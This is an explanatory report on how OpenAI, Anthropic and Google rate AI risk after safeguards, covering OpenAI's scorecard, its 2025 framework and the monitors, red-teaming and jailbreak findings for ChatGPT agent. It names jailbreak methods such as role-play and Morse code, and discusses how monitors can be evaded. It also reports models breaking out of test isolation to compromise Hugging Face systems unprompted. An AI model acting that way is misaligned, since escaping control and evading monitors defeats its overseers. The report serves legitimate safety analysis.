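# How frontier AI developers rate risk after safeguards, and what those ratings depend on

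## What a rating after safeguards measures

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, may be able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Their developers publish frameworks for deciding when such a model is safe to release. A developer following one of these frameworks estimates what the model could do without safeguards, then how much risk remains with refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits in place. The developer's conclusion about the remaining risk is the post-mitigation rating, which is sometimes a grade but today is more often a finding that the risk is acceptable.

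The same model can pose very different risks depending on whether people use it through the company's service or run their own copy. Suppose someone asks for help with growing a dangerous pathogen through the company's chat service. The model's training makes it likely to refuse. If it doesn't, a classifier, which is a separate model that checks requests and answers, can block the exchange. Staff who monitor usage may also notice the account and close it. If the same person has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs them on rented hardware, there is no classifier or monitoring, and further training may remove the refusals as well. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason for guarding weights, because whoever obtains or alters them may be able to remove any safeguard "trained into or deployed with the model".

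### From capability to residual risk

A capability threshold describes in advance a dangerous level of ability that triggers required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed. Google defines its Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Because a threshold concerns the model without its safeguards, a better filter does not move a model back below it, and crossing it does not settle whether a release is safe.

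A model's pre-mitigation risk, which Google calls inherent risk, is the risk it would pose with no safeguards. Testers have to remove the safeguards to estimate it. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using its strongest settings and the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it may also retrain the model on dangerous tasks. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a model after release.

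The results are often unclear. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing is also weak evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A statement that a model "is treated as" having reached a threshold may therefore mean only that the developer could not rule it out.

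A post-mitigation rating describes residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. To judge it, Google considers how well the safeguards work, what happens if someone gets around them, how widely the company will offer the model, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before. When a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Neither company sets a numerical threshold for its standard, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

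In its assessment, Google also considers what other publicly available models already offer. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, a new release adds little risk. This added risk is called the marginal risk. The reasoning seems right for a single release, since an attacker will tend to pick the least guarded model. But it also means that one company's careless release makes everyone else's releases easier to justify, just when the world has become more dangerous. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards on these grounds only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival release, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival.

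These ratings also cover only very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, sets the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident could therefore be catastrophic under California law but fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the law's definition in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

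### A rating holds for a deployment scope

Residual risk depends on the safeguards and on who is using the model for what, so a rating applies to the model as deployed. The products, users, tools and settings that the rating covers are its deployment scope. If any of these change, the rating may no longer apply, even if the model's weights stay the same.

A rating can stop applying when the developer changes the model or how people can use it. OpenAI says that letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights, or adding significant new features can void its existing reports on that model. Access to tools matters for similar reasons. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold for the first time. OpenAI says Astra can discover previously unknown weaknesses in many well-defended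 systems and work out attacks on them without a human directing the individual steps, but only "with the right tools and access". A version that can only return text in a chat window is less useful to an attacker, so its rating would not carry over to a version that can run code on a live network.

A rating after safeguards also depends on who uses the model. Anthropic's log of revisions to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for tiered access, under which vetted partners could use a model with some safeguards adjusted. The vetting is meant to make up for the weaker filters. A finding that risk is acceptable for those partners would not show that it is acceptable for the general public. Google likewise notes that small private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large public ones.

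Even if the developer changes nothing, outsiders can raise the residual risk by finding a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks that bear on cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the top score for capability gain goes to a jailbreak that gets performance similar to that of a model with no safeguards. If such a jailbreak circulates, a launch-day rating can go out of date within hours, because the risk from users who have the jailbreak rises toward the pre-mitigation level and stays there until the developer fixes the flaw or something else stops them.

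A rating also covers only a limited period of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides that life into research in sealed test environments, internal deployment (employees using the model for practical work) and external deployment. The company relies on different protections at each stage and asks whether the combination is enough for the model's capabilities and access. Confidence in the public product's safeguards is not evidence about a test environment where researchers have switched those safeguards off.

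### Three routes to severe harm

A safeguard works against a particular way of causing harm. A person can misuse the model through the developer's service, or can misuse weights that someone has stolen or the developer has released. The model can also take harmful action without anyone asking for it.

Developers use deployment safeguards against misuse through the service. OpenAI sorts the arguments for these safeguards into three claims: users cannot get dangerous help from the model, or monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large, or the people with access will not use the model for dangerous purposes. Refusal training and resistance to jailbreaks support the first claim. Classifiers, human investigators and account bans support the second, and identity checks support the third.

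Another advantage of a service is that the developer can switch it off. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this makes misuse of a model behind an API, the interface through which customers' software reaches it, relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably happen, and the company will probably notice it, before anything large. This argument is plausible for much of cybercrime, where attackers repeat themselves, but weaker for biology. OpenAI picks the capabilities it tracks partly because their harms are immediate or have no feasible remedy, and the first successful misuse involving a contagious pathogen might already be large-scale.

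None of this helps once someone else has the weights, so developers use security controls to guard against theft. In 2024, for example, Anthropic planned to require several people to authorize access to the weights, make that access temporary, monitor automatically for unusual activity, and place fake weights on the network as traps for intruders. But the research organization RAND, in a report Anthropic cites, judges that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

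Once a developer deliberately releases a model's weights, there is no longer any point in guarding them against theft. The remaining protection comes mostly from what the developer kept out of the model, for example by filtering dangerous material from the training data. The developer can also argue that the marginal risk is small, but it cannot take the weights back if it is wrong. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats this as a separate regulatory gap in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which has a heading on stronger safeguards for "irreversible release".

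Harmful action by the model itself has already happened in a limited form, although it sounds like the most speculative route to harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so that testers could see their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target it. A model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users is called misalignment. Measures against it include training the model to follow instructions reliably, limiting its permissions and internet access, having another model watch its actions, and requiring a person to approve risky steps. Some of these resemble the safeguards against malicious customers, but they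 must work even when no customer is malicious, and often inside the company before any release.

Developers list deployment safeguards and security controls separately because each does almost nothing about the problem the other addresses. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's classifier, and securing the weights does not stop a customer from misusing the service. The likely attackers also differ. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. The risks also start at different times, since somebody can steal a model as soon as it exists, months before there is a service to protect. In METR's count of twelve published policies, all include deployment measures, and all but that of the South Korean company Naver include security for the weights.

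Measures against a misaligned model are harder to place in this division. OpenAI lists them separately. Google counts them as deployment measures, and adds that security controls also guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company. Such copying would leave the weights outside the developer's control and without safeguards, as a theft would. OpenAI also worries that a model with strong hacking ability might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that the company relies on to track every other risk. Strong protection against one route to harm cannot make up for a gap in another, so a finding that overall risk is acceptable has to hold for the least protected route.

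### Who writes the frameworks, and why

Developers write these frameworks and apply them to their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to do so, and version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. METR had introduced the general idea that year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in late 2023 with a framework that recorded its ratings on a scorecard, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one.

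Anthropic says it wanted conditional commitments, of the form "if a model can do this, then we must have these safeguards", for risks that did not yet exist but might arrive quickly. It hoped a written rule would push its staff to have safeguards ready before a launch. It also hoped to start a "race to the top" in which competitors adopted similar rules and governments eventually turned them into law. After two and a half years, Anthropic considers the results mixed. It built better safeguards and other companies adopted similar rules, but the thresholds did little to create agreement about how large the risks are, and government action has been slow.

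Anthropic names California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as rules that have begun to require frameworks of this kind. In the passages that METR reproduces, the Californian and European rules leave much to the developers. California requires a large developer to publish its framework, comply with it, and describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. The European code tells signatories to define appropriate tiers of risk. In both cases, developers still set the thresholds for their own models and can change them. OpenAI, for example, said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

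## OpenAI's 2023 scorecard

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Under it, the company graded each model's risk twice, once without safeguards and once with them, and recorded the grades on a scorecard. The grade with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI was trying to measure residual risk with test scores, whereas under later frameworks developers mostly argue for a judgement about it.

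### The grades and the gates

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). The scorecard also had a row for "unknown unknowns", dangers OpenAI had not yet thought of. Each category had four grades, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
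| Cybersecurity | Helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example more than twice as fast | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all kinds of software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| CBRN | No more useful than textbooks or search engines | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
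| Persuasion | Matches a low-quality article | Matches typical human writing | Matches someone who can sway a whole country | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Takes single actions on instruction | Chains actions together and acquires resources | Does open-ended AI research tasks on a real codebase | Survives and copies itself unaided, steals its own weights, or does AI research with no human involvement |

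OpenAI called its estimates for the Medium level and above speculative. In the CBRN row, Medium and High differ mainly in who the model helps. At Medium it helps experts, and OpenAI considered that risk limited because experts already have the training and have a reputation to lose. At High, it could help someone who has taken an introductory biology course create a threat.

OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below in every category, so a model that scored High without safeguards could be released if the safeguards brought it down to Medium. OpenAI could develop a model further only if its post-mitigation score was High or below, although work to make the model safer could continue. If a model scored Critical before safeguards, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told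 it to.

The framework describes a hypothetical case in which a newly trained model scores High for persuasion. The Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, which stops the release, and staff propose safeguards. The company's leadership approves the plan and the board does not overrule it. In tests through the rest of development, the model keeps scoring High without the safeguards and Medium with them. An outside auditor confirms this, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI releases the model.

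Security requirements depended on the pre-mitigation score instead. Once a model reached High without safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its security to prevent anyone from bypassing the safeguards by stealing the model. In the imagined case, the fall to Medium allows the release but leaves the security requirement in place, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards.

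The security rule used the right score but was vague about what OpenAI had to do. OpenAI's own security team decided what was enough. The framework listed measures that better security "might" require, such as limiting access to named people and running the model only in restricted environments. Outsiders could infer from a published High score that better security was required, but they had no grade for the security itself.

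### One model before and after safeguards

OpenAI planned to get the two scores by running the same tests on different versions of a model. For the pre-mitigation score, it would use versions without safeguards, including some it had trained further for a particular kind of misuse. For the post-mitigation score, it would use the model with its safety measures in place.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for several tests. A system card is the safety document a developer publishes alongside a model. Deep research is a product that searches the web in many steps and writes reports, and it ran on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI launched the post-mitigation version. The pre-mitigation version lacked the extra safety training and never went to customers.

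One test asked for long answers about making a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has worked on dangerous pathogens for national security. The questions covered five stages, from the first idea to releasing the agent. Without web browsing, the pre-mitigation version scored above 20% in every category. The launched version reliably refused and scored 0% on all the steps needed for physical success.

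Scores on other biology tests differed little between the two versions. One test had 350 multiple-choice questions, some with images, about what had gone wrong in a virology experiment. With browsing, the pre-mitigation version got 62% and the launched version 55%, both above the average human score. On a published set of questions about hazardous biology, both versions got 90%. These questions look more like ordinary laboratory work, so a model trained to refuse weapons requests is less likely to refuse them. The launched model had lost little of the knowledge the tests covered, and had mainly stopped answering when a question's harmful purpose was obvious.

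OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated its deep research model Medium risk in all four categories, after safeguards. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. In tests based on hacking competitions, the launched version solved 47% of the professional-level tasks without browsing, which was enough for Medium but not High.

The Safety Advisory Group evidently did not rely on the 0%, which on its own might have suggested a Low for biology. The month before, OpenAI (2025) had reported a similar result in the system card for a smaller model, o3-mini, whose safeguarded version reliably refused the same kind of weapons questions. The group still gave o3-mini the same grades after safeguards as before, "to err on the side of caution". This was sensible, but it meant that the grades after safeguards added no information.

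This mattered little while every model was rated Medium or below, since OpenAI could release those models regardless of their safeguards. But several biology tests suggested that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats, which would mean a High rating. The decision to release the next models would depend on whether the second grade was right.

### Why the second score was unreliable

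In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the method, calling it the "flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". It did not explain the flaw in that change log entry, but the two system cards show several problems.

A score of 0% on a fixed set of questions shows only that the model refuses those questions as written. Someone determined to get an answer will rephrase the question. Red teamers, whom OpenAI hired to attack the system and find its weaknesses, got past some of deep research's refusals with role-playing, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. They mostly tested other subjects, such as privacy and dangerous advice, so neither their results nor the 0% score proves whether the refusals on biological weapons would have withstood the same methods.

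The tests of o3-mini on nuclear and radiological weapons have the same weakness. Ten experts held 123 conversations with the version without safeguards. They first rated eight of these conversations High, though later reviewers lowered all eight ratings. When OpenAI gave the safeguarded version the prompts from those eight conversations, every response was rated Low, and most were refusals. The experts had written the prompts for a model that did not refuse, so they had no reason to disguise their requests. An attacker using the real product would see the refusal and change tactics.

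A low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. In January 2025, OpenAI let the public try to jailbreak a near-final version of o3-mini on subjects such as extremism and self-harm, in a contest run by the company Gray Swan. The average success rate was 3.6%. If each attempt independently had that chance of working, an attacker would have a 52% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and 97% in 100. These figures are rough, because some requests may never work, while an attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often.

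An average score also hides how well the best attacks work. StrongReject, an academic test of common jailbreaks, can be scored over all the jailbreaks or only over the most effective tenth for each prompt. In the o3-mini card, the older model GPT-4o scored 37% on the stricter measure, where 100% would mean it never gave an unsafe answer. In the deep research card a few weeks later, OpenAI averaged over every jailbreak, and GPT-4o scored 89%. OpenAI made the change because errors in the automatic grading affect the stricter measure more. That is a fair statistical reason, but the stricter measure better reflects real attacks, because attackers will use whichever technique works best.

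The before-and-after comparison also didn't isolate the effect of the safeguards, because the two versions had gone through different training. On a test of fixing faulty laboratory instructions, o3-mini scored 18% without safeguards and 23% with them. The increase probably came from other differences in training. Such differences could also lower a score, so part of any fall may not be due to the safeguards.

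The method could also make a release look riskier than it was. OpenAI defined every grade by what the model can do, so a model's grade could fall only if it did less in a test. Monitoring, account bans and access limits don't change the model's answers, so they couldn't lower its score. Yet OpenAI had said in the framework that restricting a release to trusted parties might be an effective safeguard. For autonomy, the framework's illustrative scorecard included a hypothetical example in which safeguards left a model unable to chain actions together. Such safeguards would have lowered the score, but they would also have made a product like deep research useless.

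OpenAI had promised to look for the "worst known case" after safeguards as well as before. It could have given testers time to break the refusals and then scored the answers they got, which would have been much better than replaying old prompts. But the result would still have depended on how skilled the testers were and how long they tried, so a single percentage would not mean much unless OpenAI also reported both. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests measuring red teamers' success against the resources they use.

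OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, claimed that the scorecard let the company "verify that our interventions reduce risk to acceptable levels". OpenAI dropped the method two months later. The scorecard probably did no harm in practice, because no release had depended on the second score being right. OpenAI said in April that none of its models had yet been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards.

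### A public grade and a fixed rule

Parts of the scorecard were better than the method behind it. OpenAI's web page for o3-mini showed a grade for each category at the top, with the rules for release and further development underneath. A non-technical reader could see that the model was rated Medium for biology and that Medium was the highest grade at which OpenAI could release a model. But the page gave only one grade per category, and the framework had called for two. Publishing both would have shown how much a model's safety depended on its safeguards.

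OpenAI had also written the rule before it knew how its next models would score. If a model stayed at High after safeguards, the company would have had to withhold it, or publicly break or change the rule. The standard that replaced the rule, "sufficiently minimize", leaves more room for argument. The framework also promised independent audits of the scores and allowed the board to reverse the leadership's decisions.

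However, a fixed rule depends on the quality of the score it uses. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a reaction to the original document, called the framework underspecified and noted that all its tests were only illustrative. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was pleased that the framework existed but thought it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. He also thought the thresholds for Critical were too high. His worry about gaming was reasonable, because more refusal training would easily lower the score on openly dangerous questions, whether or not it stopped a persistent attacker.

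OpenAI removed the Low and Medium ratings from the framework in April 2025, saying they had played no operational part in its work. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, reported only that the models did not reach High in any category. The lower ratings may well have made little difference inside the company, since both allowed release. But a move from Low to Medium had given outsiders an early warning, as it did for cybersecurity when deep research came out.

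## OpenAI's 2025 framework and ChatGPT agent

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI stopped grading models a second time with safeguards in place. It still tests a model without safeguards to see whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards planned for a particular release "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At first no release depended on this judgement, because OpenAI rated its models below High. The first release that did was ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run code for its user, in July.

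### From test results to a finding

OpenAI begins with automated tests of a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. For each test, it decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, such as doubts about a test's method. The Safety Advisory Group considers the scores, but they don't settle its decision. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower work such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

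If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. They list the plausible ways this release could lead to severe harm and match each one with safeguards. For each safeguard, they decide how to measure its effectiveness and set a minimum result. They also estimate the residual risk and note important limitations in the evidence.

This improves on the scorecard because staff can now take a monitoring team or an identity check into account if they can measure how well it works.

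The Safety Advisory Group weighs the safeguards against the model's capabilities, the threat, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend the release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At the Critical threshold, which OpenAI first applied to a model in 2026, the company must also sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

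In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing a risk. They are stronger in one respect, since staff now have to test each safeguard separately, but OpenAI gives no rule for combining the results. If a model's refusals fall a little short of their minimum while its monitoring does very well, two careful readers of the Safeguards Report could disagree about whether to approve the release, and both could use the framework to defend their answer.

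### Three claims about malicious users

In Appendix C of the framework, OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and of the evidence that might show they work. It groups the safeguards against malicious users under three claims: robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access. For every known and plausible way a user could cause severe harm, at least one claim has to hold.

Robustness means that users can't get dangerous help out of the model. OpenAI can train the model to refuse, remove dangerous material from its training data, or edit the model's internal activity while it runs. It also has to make the refusals resist jailbreaks. As evidence, OpenAI proposes to measure how often red teamers succeed relative to the resources they use. It could also count the jailbreaks found in earlier releases and use results from public benchmarks and from bounties paid for finding jailbreaks. Unlike the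 scorecard's fixed questions, these measures account for attackers who adapt.

With usage monitoring, OpenAI accepts that some dangerous answers will get through, but argues that it will catch the user before the harm grows too large. This requires models that detect harmful requests, automatic blocking, human investigators, account bans and a way to contact the police. OpenAI suggests that it could report its reviewers' target and past response times, and how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. It also suggests testing how much of the harmful material each monitor catches, and how many accounts a red teamer can create before anyone notices.

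The third claim is that the people who get access will not use the model to cause severe harm. OpenAI would support this claim with identity checks, long-standing customer relationships, usage limits that differ between customers, and measures to stop banned users from signing up again. The only evidence it proposes is a gradual release to wider groups with careful monitoring for abuse. The case for trusting users would therefore depend on monitoring them, and a patient attacker could behave well until the wider release.

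### Illustrative safeguards and required security

OpenAI calls all of these safeguards illustrative and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. It could release a High model without identity checks, for example, if it judged that the other safeguards were enough. But OpenAI does require the security controls in the last part of the appendix, writing that it "will require the following practices for High capability models".

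The required practices include several layers of protection around the company's systems, encryption, strong authentication, and limiting access to staff who need it for their jobs. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Security staff must be on call around the clock, and outside auditors must check the controls regularly.

OpenAI also requires a model at High to have security controls while it is still in development, but safeguards against misuse only have to be ready before an external release. For AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, the High threshold triggers only security controls. Treating the two differently makes some sense, because a chat product and a coding tool may need different filters, but the servers that hold the weights need protection for any product.

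But the mandatory controls are harder to check than the optional safeguards. OpenAI proposes measurements for the safeguards, such as detection rates and patching times, but doesn't say which attackers the security controls must be able to stop. Some of the wording is also loose. For example, access to a model "may require additional approvals". The main outside check is the audits, whose findings OpenAI promises to summarize publicly from time to time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thinks OpenAI should be doing most of this for its existing models, before it has one worth stealing.

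### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI product that controls a web browser, and added a tool for running code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it thought that recent improvements, though each had looked small, might together have put the model over the threshold.

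The test results were mixed enough to make this a real choice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave the version without refusals ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's o3 model had averaged 1.5. It beat OpenAI's earlier models on a test of repairing faulty laboratory procedures but scored below the median expert. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with it. They thought it might reduce days of research to minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

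Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called ChatGPT agent the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* describes the safeguards as "load-bearing" for the first time, because OpenAI was now arguing that safeguards made a model safe, rather than that the model lacked the dangerous ability. The same post questions whether ChatGPT agent was the first model to need them. o3, released in April, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had not explained why that did not amount to meaningful help.

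A month before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to reach High. It had already put early versions of the new safeguards on o3 and other models, partly to fix problems in its human review process. If AI Lab Watch is right about o3, that model had some of the protection a High model needs, though in a less developed form.

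### The layers around the model

OpenAI based the safeguards on a study of how an attack might work. The company and outside specialists traced the steps by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and identified those where a model could help most. They concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, views this finding favourably in *Risky Business* because such a long effort gives a company the chance to detect the pattern and step in. OpenAI warns that the study depends on assumptions about attackers' motives and resources and how much help a model gives. A later model that did more of the work in one session would leave the company less time to detect an attack.

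As the first layer, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about dual-use biology, which can be used for both medicine and weapons.

The second layer is a pair of monitors that check all the product's traffic, including the user's messages, the model's use of tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first picks out anything related to biology. A slower reasoning model then rates how dangerous that content is and determines whether the user may see it.

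In addition to the monitors, automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats look for accounts to ban. OpenAI also set up a team to patch jailbreaks after the launch and offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain.

In the system card, OpenAI sums up its case under robustness, enforcement and access control. The first two match the framework's claims about robustness and usage monitoring, but "access control" refers to the security controls that keep outsiders from stealing a version of the model without refusals, rather than to trust-based access. ChatGPT agent was a consumer product, so OpenAI could hardly argue that it trusted everyone who signed up. Its program to give vetted biologists more detailed answers was still in preparation. OpenAI's argument that its safeguards protected against misuse through the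 service therefore depended entirely on robustness and usage monitoring.

### How well the monitors performed

OpenAI tested the layers separately, mostly on difficult material.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Prompts by red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | Safe answers to 87.9% |
| Model's training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | Safe answers to 96.9% |
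| Fast classifier | A mixture resembling real traffic | Caught 96.0% of the biology; 73.7% of what it flagged was biology |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version | Caught 83.8% of the dangerous content; 64.7% of its flags were correct |

The reasoning monitor missed about 16% of dangerous items, but an attacker who needs weeks of help has to get past it many times. If each dangerous answer had an independent 16% chance of getting through, an attacker would get three in a row past the monitor less than once in 200 tries. The chances are not independent, though, because a trick that gets past the monitor once will probably work again, and the attacker can then repeat it without setting off an alarm. For this reason, OpenAI focused mainly on universal jailbreaks.

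About a third of the reasoning monitor's flags in this test were false alarms, and the share would probably be higher in ordinary use, where very few people want to make a weapon. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred blocking some harmless answers to missing dangerous ones. But automatically banning every flagged user would shut out many students and scientists, so the company needs human reviewers, and the protection depends on how fast they work. OpenAI's system card contains no figures on their response times.

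The framework also calls for a minimum result for each safeguard. OpenAI states that the fast classifier had to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, but it gives no minimum for the reasoning monitor, so outsiders can't tell how far above the minimum the monitor's 83.8% was. The public card summarizes a longer internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI says it left details out of the card that might help attackers.

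### What the red teamers found

Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get weapons information out of an early version of the full product. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each of those 16 sets or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

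The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it discovered seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but at launch it had not yet shared the updated system with the institute for further tests.

The institute had advantages that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that the testers could read the company's internal policies and the monitors' reasoning, and that the company had switched off account bans for them. Between May and August they sent more than a dozen detailed reports on the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Some concerned gaps where harmful content could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A monitor's detection rate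 doesn't account for content that never reaches the monitor, so only a test of the complete product would have found these gaps.

OpenAI reports that, by the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary user who tried would probably be banned before finding one. This is the best evidence for the safeguards, since it comes from skilled outsiders who had broken earlier versions. But the testers were exempt from bans, so their testing did not show how well bans work.

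OpenAI tested that separately by sending the red teamers' traffic through its usual enforcement process for two days. The process queued every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. AI Lab Watch still doubts that bans will work, because a banned person can use several accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against this, and Appendix C suggests a suitable test, in which red teamers see how many accounts they can create undetected. The system card doesn't include a result for such a test.

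FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed to resist biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

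OpenAI then checked whether the safeguarded product could help beginners. It asked people without a background in biology, most of them contractors trained in other sciences, to take hour-long quizzes about making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and one with ChatGPT agent available. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, and its statistical tests suggest there wasn't one, but the abrin results are consistent with a moderate improvement.

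OpenAI relies on this study for more than it can support. OpenAI considered the risk that a user might combine harmless-looking information collected over many sessions, and rated it low because the novices in the study had gained little from the product. But the novices had an hour for each quiz, and OpenAI's own threat model assumes an attacker who persists for weeks or months.

After the launch, outside testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in the released product. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker control a user's session and impersonate that user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Appendix C proposes this kind of patching time as evidence. These flaws were unrelated to biological weapons, but OpenAI could also publish how quickly it fixes biological jailbreaks.

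### Why OpenAI accepted the remaining risk

OpenAI admitted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after the launch. It considered the risk sufficiently minimized because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, people looking for one might lose their accounts, and the company expected to discover and fix any that became public. The Safety Advisory Group agreed.

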